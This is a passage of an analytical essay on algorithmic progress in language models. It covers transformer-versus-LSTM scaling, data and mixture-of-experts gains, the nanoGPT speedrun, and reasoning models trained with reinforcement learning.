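In a second set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on web text. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training, separately for each design. Reducible loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTM, C^−0.089 for the retro transformer and C^−0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the refinements made since 2017 reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by a roughly constant factor. Both improve faster than the LSTM, so their advantage over it grows with scale.

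According to these curves, a retro transformer trained with 10^15 FLOPs matches an LSTM trained with about 6 times as much compute. At 10^17 FLOPs, the factor is about 30. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, the study's figure for compute in 2023, the factor is about 1,300.

Part of that 1,300 comes from changing the balance between model size and training data, which needs no new architecture. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured large models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times as much compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that this was too little data for large models. Under their formula, the developer would train a model 2.8 times as large on 3.5 times as much data.

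Gundlach and colleagues put Kaplan's split into the Chinchilla formula and calculated how much compute a well-balanced model would need to reach the same loss. Around 10^19 FLOPs, the two rules give almost the same model, so switching gains nothing. The gain is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, and extrapolating the formula to 10^25 gives about 45-fold. In a similar calculation, Ho and colleagues got only 2-fold to 4-fold for the leading models of their time. The larger figures apply only if developers would have kept following Kaplan's rule at budgets thousands of times larger without noticing a problem, which seems unlikely.

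Gundlach and colleagues break the total gain at 2023 compute into three factors. Because gains multiply, each factor's share of the credit is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total:

| Change | Gain | Base-10 logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer with Kaplan's split | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Improvements treated as fixed discounts | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
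| Total | About 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two changes whose gains depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the progress. The third factor is roughly the 1.33 from the retro transformer multiplied by an assumed gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts, a technique described below.

By this measure, progress in training language models looks very lumpy. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. It excludes the study's rough estimates of a 3-fold gain from better data and a 1.6-fold gain from better tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Including both would raise the total to about 16,000 and lower the transformer's share to about 60%.

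Developers with little compute gained far less from the same ideas. At around 10^15 FLOPs, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured, combined with those they took from other studies, multiply to a total of about 76-fold. A university group with a few chips could therefore get less than a hundredfold gain from a decade of progress, even if it read the same papers as the largest companies. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, uses the higher totals in the study's first version. It reports that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute grew with the industry's, but only every 13 months for those who stayed at 10^18 FLOPs. Nearly all of the progress at 10^18 FLOPs came from the transformer.

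### Progress of 63% a year, or none

When the gain from one insight grows with scale, it can look like a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same method but more compute each time, the models would become about 63% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, they would have a constant twofold advantage, so their efficiency would improve by 0% a year.

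The 63% follows from the exponents above. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39. If compute rises 3.5-fold a year, the gain grows by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63, each year without any new discovery.

A smooth exponential trend in efficiency is therefore weak evidence for granular innovation. It could come from hundreds of small discoveries, or from one large discovery whose benefits grow as developers buy more chips. The two would look the same on a graph until compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms do nothing unless compute grows too. In this model, progress would eventually stop if compute stopped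 growing, however many researchers kept working, which matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

### Weak points in the measurement

The most obvious weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOPs, so the figure for 2023 extends the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of making the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's 25% smaller or larger. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs and changed only the slope beyond it, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they changed the exponent throughout. The total was 6,930-fold in the study's first version.

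We can be much more confident about how the changes rank than about the total gain. If the fixed discounts are still worth 2.6-fold, the two scale-dependent changes account for about 85% of the logarithmic gain when the total is 485-fold, and about 91% when it is 35,860-fold. We can therefore be fairly confident that the transformer mattered more than the refinements that followed it, even without knowing whether the gain from it was a hundredfold or ten thousandfold.

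That confidence depends on whether the comparison was fair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years tuning transformers at large scale, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs. They admit that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. Researchers long thought plain gradient descent was far worse than Adam (an earlier form of AdamW) for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Two other choices in the experiment probably affected the result in opposite directions. The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid part of the transformer's advantage with long texts, but the LSTM's training adjustments were calculated over only 32 tokens at a time, which probably made it perform worse.

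The team did check a few alternatives, but a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one at every size, and the dropout settings an earlier study recommended also made the LSTM worse. Other research gives mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs, and a study of translation models that found little difference between transformers and a hybrid of the two.

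The reference LSTM is also artificial, because it is one a researcher could have built in 2012. Without the transformer, developers would have spent their 2023 budgets on something more like the improved recurrent networks described earlier.

### Whether mixture-of-experts is another growing gain

The 12% for fixed discounts may be too low, because the largest item in it may not be fixed. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many separate networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can store a lot in its parameters but save compute by using only a small fraction of them on each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses them all. The idea dates from 1991, and the transformer beat a recurrent version of it at translation in 2017. Many of the largest language models now combine it with the transformer.

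In an early study, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained models of many sizes and found that adding experts helped large models less than small ones. But they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, which was too little for the larger ones.

In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) let the amount of data vary, used smaller experts, and reached the opposite conclusion. They estimate that a well-designed mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that the gain passes 40-fold beyond 10^25 FLOPs. Their largest models had only 3.7 billion parameters, so the 40-fold figure is another long extrapolation.

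*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at the Chinese company Ant Group, found a smaller gain that also grows with scale. The researchers trained over 300 models and predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10^22 FLOPs. This is the most convincing of these figures because they then tested it. Their model, which used 0.85 billion parameters per token, did slightly better than a dense model with 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, but theirs used less than a seventh of the compute.

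Other papers estimate a smaller gain or give reason to doubt that it grows with scale. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) illustrates its results with a saving of 40% at 10^20 FLOPs, a gain of only 1.7-fold. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents for mixture-of-experts models as for dense ones, so adding experts would often change only the constants. A commenter on *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong post about Gundlach and colleagues' study, suggests that some of the figures are low because mixture-of-experts models need several times more data per active parameter than dense ones. A comparison that gives both the same amount would then understate the gain. The commenter reads one set of experiments as showing a 3-fold gain when the model uses an eighth of its experts and a 6-fold gain when it uses a thirty-second.

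If mixture-of-experts gave a 7-fold gain at 2023 compute, and the gains still multiply, the total gain rises from 3,360-fold to nearly 12,000-fold. The transformer's share falls from 72% to about 63%, but the combined share of the three large scale-dependent changes rises to about 97%, leaving about 3% for improvements that give the same gain at every scale.

It is harder to say whether mixture-of-experts counts as one insight. The basic idea is over thirty years old, and in 2022 it still seemed to lose its value in large models. Researchers then changed the size and number of experts and the amount of training data, none of which is a deep idea, and the technique began to look like one of the most valuable in the field. Small refinements can evidently turn a modest gain into one that grows with scale, but a logarithmic table will still list the whole gain under the big idea.

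### What "the size of an insight" can mean

The transformer has no single size. The estimates below all measure how much compute it saved, and they run from nothing to more than a thousandfold:

| Compared with | Compute used by the transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| A recurrent translator that borrowed the transformer's other techniques, 2018 | 2.3 × 10^19 | About none |
| The best earlier single network for French translation, 2017 | 2.3 × 10^19 | About 5 |
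| A recurrent French translator from 2014 | Not given | 61 |
| Other published language models (Ho and colleagues) | About 10^22 | 6.6 |
| A plain LSTM (Gundlach and colleagues) | 10^15 | About 6 |
| A plain LSTM, with Chinchilla's split (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^22 | About 1,300 |

An insight's size is therefore a gain over a stated reference at a stated amount of compute, and the right choice of each depends on the question. A historian explaining why language models have improved so much since 2012 can reasonably start from the LSTM of that time. Someone asking how far ahead an insight could put one developer should compare it with the best method the developer's rivals have, at an amount of compute they can all afford. By that standard, the transformer was a few-fold gain in 2017, and Google would have had a thousandfold lead only over a rival that kept training plain LSTMs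 for six years.

Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out some of what makes an insight valuable. It counts only FLOPs, so it misses the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks in keeping chips busy. It may barely reflect the value of methods that make training less likely to fail or that teach a trained model to follow instructions. It also fits reasoning models poorly, because they spend more compute on each answer.

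Scale dependence makes a large insight hard to recognise when it first appears. Suppose a new method is 1.2 times as compute-efficient as its rival in today's experiments, and that this advantage grows as fast as the retro transformer's did over the LSTM. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the advantage would be nearly 12-fold. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A developer who can run only small experiments would discard such a method. Counts of improvements by their size at discovery usually favour the granular view, but they would include these methods among the small improvements or omit them.

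A method whose gain grows with compute would also reward whoever kept it secret, but perhaps not for long, because more compute also makes it easier for rivals to discover the method independently. Forethought argues that large gains at high compute are hard to overlook. If nobody had invented the transformer before 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM a hundredfold at today's scale, so a team would need little skill or luck to notice the improvement.

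## Small improvements, data and engineering since 2019

Gundlach and colleagues credited only about an eighth of the progress in language models up to 2023 to small refinements of the transformer. Their experiments used the same training text throughout and measured only how well a model predicts text. Since 2019, developers have also put a great deal of work into improving their data and using their chips more fully, mostly through small improvements.

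### Old and new recipes on old and new data

In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published an experiment comparing the value of better data with that of better methods. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and a publicly documented recipe (a network design, optimiser and training settings). The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from a scrape of the whole web and was filtered by a program trained to select text that improves a model.

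Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of these, using up to 10^19 FLOPs each. Loss is not very useful for comparing models trained on different text, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, six years of improvements in data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of improvements in recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

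The gains from recipes and data were mostly independent. Across 49 combinations, adding one effect for the recipe and another for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores. But the compute savings overlap more than this suggests. Multiplying the separate savings would give a 44-fold total, whereas the 2025 recipe on 2025 data saved about 15-fold over the 2019 pair, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' refinements also saved less when tested together than the product of their separate savings.

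Newer data did not always help, either. Models trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on OpenWebText, probably because the tests cover little of the material the Pile added. The 12-fold gain therefore partly reflects the kind of test used.

Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for the largest models. A run of 10^25 FLOPs is a million times larger than their biggest run. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a lot, whereas a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it many times.

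They also think compute savings are the wrong way to value many recipe changes. As models and clusters grow, memory runs out, chips sit idle waiting for data, and the adjustments made during training can explode or shrink to nothing. Much research on recipes has gone into removing these obstacles. A change that saves no compute at 10^19 FLOPs may be necessary for a run a thousand times larger. The 3.7-fold figure is best read as the value of new recipes for training small models.

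Beren Millidge had proposed much the same experiment a year earlier, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and strongly expected it to show that most of the progress came from data. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2 trained mostly on random web pages. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts, which nobody tests. Some of the apparent gain in efficiency is therefore a change in what developers train models to be good at.

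Millidge also points to spending on training data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply it, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. The money pays for questions and worked answers written by doctors, scientists and other experts, and for practice copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb. Patel and Han's result supports Millidge only for public web text, because they did not test expert-written or synthetic data, which are central to Millidge's argument.

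Epoch AI adds that models improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little. Better data can explain that improvement more easily than methods whose gains grow with compute can. But data can't explain much of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, because they measured loss on fixed texts, and better training data lowers that loss only slightly. Data's share of progress therefore depends on whether progress means predicting text or passing tests.

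### Byrnes's breakdown

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes sorts the changes to language models into five kinds:

| Kind of change | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Mixture-of-experts, better optimisers | Under 10-fold since 2018, not counting the transformer |
| Long context | Attention that needs less memory for long texts | Very important, but no figure |
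| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster attention software, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold over a careless first version, or 3-fold many months later |
| Data | Expert-written, filtered and synthetic text | Important, but no general figure |
| Changes that are not about efficiency | Training on human feedback, long reasoning, images, tools | Not applicable |

The tenfold estimate for the core algorithm is rough. Byrnes allows up to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for five refinements that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2-fold for everything they left out. Multiplied together, these make about 9-fold, or roughly 30% a year. This figure excludes Chinchilla's correction because Byrnes counts well-chosen settings as part of the transformer.

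Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, first put the estimate at 3-fold to 5-fold and raised it after readers objected. One commenter listed more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, the optimiser Muon, gave about a twofold gain. A co-author replied that the study covered only the period up to mid-2023.

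Byrnes checked the breakdown against nanochat, a small open-source language model by Andrej Karpathy. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training that cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, the core algorithm for 5, hardware-specific optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8.

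Byrnes chose those four numbers to multiply to 600, so the check shows only that the breakdown is possible. But two of them were close to what Patel and Han measured seven months later. Byrnes guessed 8-fold for data and 5-fold for the core algorithm, and Patel and Han found 12-fold and 3.7-fold.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes much faster progress. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, Amodei says that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", changes that give the same result for less money. Small ones (about 1.2-fold) are frequent, medium ones (about 2-fold) come sometimes, and very large ones (about 10-fold) come "every once in a while". In 2020 his team estimated a gain of about 1.68-fold a year, and in 2025 he guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold.

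Whether the progress Amodei describes is lumpy depends on how often the tenfold multipliers come, which he doesn't specify. Each is equivalent to between 12 and 13 of the small ones combined. At a fourfold gain per year, the total gain over three years is 64-fold, and a company that found one tenfold multiplier in that time would get 55% of the gain from it, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it found only one in ten years, the share would be 17%.

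Byrnes could not see where such gains would come from. Fourfold a year for seven years is about 16,000-fold, and Byrnes thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. Commenters objected that Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate, not the average. If the rate rose steadily from 1.68-fold to fourfold a year over the seven years, the total would be nearly 800-fold, still far more than tenfold.

Byrnes suspects that some of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their theoretical speed. The company doubles the number of chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure falls to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. The company might call this recovery a 1.5x compute multiplier. An outsider who multiplied that by the doubling of chips would conclude that effective compute had tripled, when it had only doubled. Similarly, new chips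 may support faster low-precision arithmetic that works only after engineers adapt the training method. The gain is then counted once as better hardware and again as a better algorithm.

Published figures suggest that much of this engineering only keeps pace with growth in the number of chips. According to a commenter's list, Google reached 46% of its chips' theoretical speed when it trained PaLM on about 6,000 of them in 2022. Meta reached 38–43% on 16,000 chips in 2024 and the equivalent of 39% on 32,000 in 2025.

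Byrnes's accounting is right for separating algorithms from hardware. But this engineering still affects how far one developer can get ahead. In the example, a rival that bought the same chips but couldn't fix the bottleneck would have only two thirds as much useful compute.

Amodei can also see things that outsiders can't, including unpublished methods and the composition of private datasets. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, shows how hard it is to separate gains from methods and gains from data. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, Gopher matched two families of open models from 2023 with roughly a tenth of their training compute. A commenter presented this as evidence of large gains from methods, since DeepMind hadn't chosen Gopher's data to suit the test and the Gopher paper described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference. Byrnes pointed out that Gopher's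 dataset held about twenty times as much text from books, presumably thanks to Google's scanning project. DeepMind's advantage is roughly tenfold under either explanation, and neither has been ruled out.

### The nanoGPT speedrun

For small improvements that anyone can count, the best record is the nanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 on web text in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Under the rules in Jordan's *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), they may not change the training text, so the contest was meant to measure everything except better data. With the later times from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, its history looks like this:

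| Stage | Time at start | Time at end | Speed-up | Share of total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 16 improvements, May to December 2024 | 45 minutes | 214 seconds | 12.6 | 42% |
| Next 74 improvements, from January 2025 | 214 seconds | 67.6 seconds | 3.2 | 19% |
| One record that combined at least six changes | 67.6 seconds | 39.9 seconds | 1.7 | 9% |
| Brunborg's n-gram hints, October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 6.0 | 30% |

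Training became about 400 times faster over nearly 100 records set in under two and a half years. Until the last two records, this progress was close to a perfect example of granular innovation. Half of the 74 improvements in the second stage cut the time by 1% or less, and the largest cut it by 8%. Even the largest early step, from 22.3 minutes to 15.2, combined four changes.

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, rated how original the ideas were in the first 77 records, which made training 31 times faster. Ideas it rated shallow or moderate accounted for about a 21-fold speedup, or 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For example, one contestant cut the time by 30% by switching to a new software library for attention. The only idea METR called a breakthrough, the Muon optimiser, cut the time by about 21% when it first appeared, and developers later used it in large models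 such as Kimi K2. The time an idea saves in the contest is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters elsewhere.

Most early progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from catching up with published research. METR estimates that imported techniques gave a 6.7-fold speed-up, adapted techniques 3-fold, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6-fold. New ideas became more important as the easy imports ran out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that many of the changes that cut the record from about three minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025 had not been published anywhere else. Lists of improvements drawn from research papers would miss these changes.

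Even a tiny improvement can take a lot of work. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes how three Yale students tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made things worse. The one that worked lets each attention head learn how much to reduce the information about a word that the network already has. It took about 15 lines of code and cut 0.6 seconds from an 81.8-second training run. The students concluded that adding to the program was easier than replacing any part of it, because a replacement had to beat something others had spent months tuning.

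METR (2026) estimated from interviews and an AI model's reading of the code that each further 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, and that the hours needed stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. Ten of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the speed-up. METR chose to study the speedrun partly because its progress had been so regular.

Then Herman Brunborg made training six times faster in one step, a larger gain than all the other improvements since January 2025 combined. While the graphics chips train the model, the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, use 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which token usually follows each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some rarely repeated passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*,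 loss falls from between 3.4 and 4.6 to less than 0.2, but most of the benefit comes from ordinary phrases. At METR's rate of 16 hours per 1%, a sixfold speed-up would have taken about 2,800 hours, more than the 1,650 that METR estimated for the whole contest up to April 2026.

Weaker versions came first, as Christiano would expect. An earlier record had added a table of word pairs and cut the time by 5%, and the record just before Brunborg's included a much larger table. But nobody could have predicted a sixfold gain by extending a trend of 1% steps. The gain also depends on using information from far more text than the model trains on, so the largest step came from a new way to use data, even though the contest fixed the training text.

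It is unclear how much of this would help a large model. A model trained for a few seconds sees very little text, so a table can supply a lot that it had no time to learn, but a model trained on trillions of tokens probably has less to gain. Some earlier improvements did help a larger model. When Jordan applied the October 2024 version to a model twelve times as large, training cost 2.5 times less than Karpathy's baseline, compared with a speed-up of at least 3.4-fold on the small model. Good ideas can also fail in the contest, since several optimisers the Yale students tried need more than its roughly 1,500 training steps to show a benefit.

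Byrnes cares about such records because the sudden takeoff he forecasts depends on researchers quickly getting close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. He reads the history of language models as evidence that they do. The first seven months of the speedrun fit that reading, because contestants got a 12.6-fold gain mostly by adopting known methods. Brunborg's record fits it less well, because a sixfold gain was still available on the same chips after two years and more than 90 records.

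### Whether better data is granular

Data usually improves through many small additions, and no single web page or expert's answer makes much difference to a model. This is granular progress by the definition used so far. But Hanson's conclusion may not follow, because he expects small improvements to be spread among many developers, and a rich developer can buy many pieces of data at once.

About 47 improvements of 5% compound to a tenfold lead, and no single team is likely to discover them all. But a company could buy the equivalent in data, or already own it, as Google owned its scanned books. Its lead would then come from many small pieces of data, all held by one company.

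There are also reasons to expect data to spread. Rivals can hire the same suppliers, download the public collections that Patel and Han used, or generate training text with a strong model, including a competitor's. These routes work better for some data than for others. A rival can filter the same web pages, but it can't reconstruct millions of books it has never had.

Data and ideas are not always easy to separate either. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero generated all its own training games, and people usually credit its success to the method, not the games. A filter that picks out useful web pages is also a method, even if a table lists its benefit under "data". A 12-fold gain from data could therefore include one or two large ideas about how to select text, along with a lot of routine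 collection and cleaning.

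## Reasoning models of 2024 and 2025

Most of the measurements so far concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers then adapt the model to particular uses in post-training. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers used reinforcement learning in post-training to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Forethought thinks this change was probably the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

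### Training on answers a program can check

The developer starts with a pretrained model and many questions whose answers a program can check, such as competition problems with numerical answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to each question, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random. A program checks the final answers, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful solutions more likely and failed ones less likely. After thousands of rounds, the model finds correct answers far more often, without being shown any worked solutions during this training.

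*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one version in detail. The model writes 16 solutions to each question, and each earns a reward r of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (It can also earn a reward for following the required layout.) DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each solution with the others in its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

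If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets A = +1.73 and each wrong one gets A = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every word in the correct solutions and lowers it in the wrong ones, in proportion to A, but limits how far the model can move in one step. If only one solution is right, its A is +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because there is no difference to compare.

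When training rewards only the final answer, a solution that gets there through a lucky mistake earns as much credit as a sound one. But sound reasoning succeeds more often, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million solutions, enough for training to reinforce reliable habits over lucky mistakes.

DeepSeek's formula probably wasn't the important idea. An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward. DeepSeek's method saves compute by doing without that network, but when DeepSeek carefully tuned the older method on a set of maths problems, it did nearly as well.

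### What happened to the scores

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), with results for an early version, o1-preview, and for o1 itself:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, most common answer in 64 attempts | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
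| Codeforces, rating in programming contests | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

GPT-4o's Codeforces rating was in the 11th percentile of human competitors, and o1's was in the 89th. The gains were uneven. Human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some writing tasks, and ARC Prize found that o1 got only modest scores on its puzzles.

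Some of the programming results also relied on hand-made additions. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of o1 that placed in the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model wrote many programs for each problem, and a strategy designed by OpenAI chose which 50 to submit. The model scored 213 points with this strategy, but OpenAI calculated that it would have averaged 156 by submitting programs at random.

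R1-Zero is the clearest case of the training method working alone, because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples of reasoning. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common as it began to check its own work. The improvement was spread over the whole run, though it would have looked like a sudden leap to anyone who compared only the first and last versions. There was one jump, at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

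The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for a little over eight days and cost about $202,000 at rental prices. That figure excludes failed experiments and the much larger cost of pretraining. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the more readable R1 in several further stages.

### A tenfold gain, with a running cost

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the improvement from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the test scores of OpenAI's GPT models against training compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1, then divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models lay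 between 1 and 100, centred on about 10. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

The estimate is rough because outsiders have to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and the curves are based on few models. The tests are also skewed towards questions with clear answers, although only about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement. They think the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's. That fits Ho's earlier estimate of about 7-fold for the transformer, but not the 1,300-fold that Gundlach and colleagues later calculated against plain LSTMs.

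Epoch AI's best guess is that overall software progress is tenfold a year, which would make the gain from reasoning equal to about one year of progress. At the slower rate Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, it would equal a little over two years. Both estimates are well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, even though AIME scores jumped enormously.

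A reasoning model also costs more to run. On 366 competition problems from 2024, R1 generated an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o generated 711 and solved 24.7%. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain in Claude, measured on a logarithmic scale, to training and half to longer thinking, so each accounts for a roughly threefold gain.

If a developer instead used ten times as much compute for pretraining, Chinchilla's rule implies that it would train a model roughly three times as large, so each token would take roughly three times as much compute to generate. R1 generated 12 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. A tenfold gain from reasoning is therefore less economical than it sounds for a company answering millions of easy questions, though it may be well worth the extra compute for a few hard ones. The extra tokens help little without the reasoning training,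 since taking a majority vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's AIME score by only four points.

### Why it took until 2024

Nearly every part of the method was public by 2022. Researchers had found that language models solve harder problems when a prompt asks for intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In 2021, other researchers had trained a separate model to pick the best of many solutions. STaR (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. R1-Zero uses most of the same method, except that in STaR the model learned nothing from its failed attempts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math (2024) in the same line of work.

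Some published ideas turned out to be distractions, and the problem was simpler than several years of research had made it look. DeepSeek tried process supervision, which rewards each correct step as well as the final answer, but found that steps are hard to define and harder to grade, and that a model doing the grading is easy to exploit. It also tried the kind of tree search that AlphaGo used, but text offers far more possible continuations than a board game.

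Earlier researchers mainly lacked a good enough model to start from. DeepSeek first tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. The method worked once DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

Simple probability explains part of this. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts contain a correct solution, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, 15% of groups contain one. R1-Zero started with a score of 15.6% on AIME, and at that rate 93% of groups would contain a correct solution if all the problems were equally hard. However, a weak model could start with easier problems, so this doesn't mean that small models can't learn.

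DeepSeek did succeed with one small model, Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had designed for mathematics. After DeepSeek's training, it scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. It was about the same size as the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, so what a model learns in pretraining must matter as well as its size. DeepSeek notes that its large base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many worked solutions.

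The gain from reinforcement learning probably grows with scale, as the transformer's did, but nobody has measured how fast. A 32-billion-parameter model trained by DeepSeek's method reached 47.0% on AIME and the 671-billion-parameter R1-Zero reached 77.9%, but the two had different pretraining data. Forethought expects the method to depend on scale but calls the evidence inconclusive. A proper test would have to vary pretraining and post-training together. It would also need a way to measure performance on unfamiliar tasks, where reinforcement learning may matter most.

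### Four months to a match

Rivals followed o1 quickly:

| Date | Model | Developer | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 44.6% |
| November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | Not compared here |
| November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 50.0% |
| December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | Not compared here |
| December 2024 | o1, full release | OpenAI | 79.2% |
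| January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 79.8% |
| January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 77.5% |

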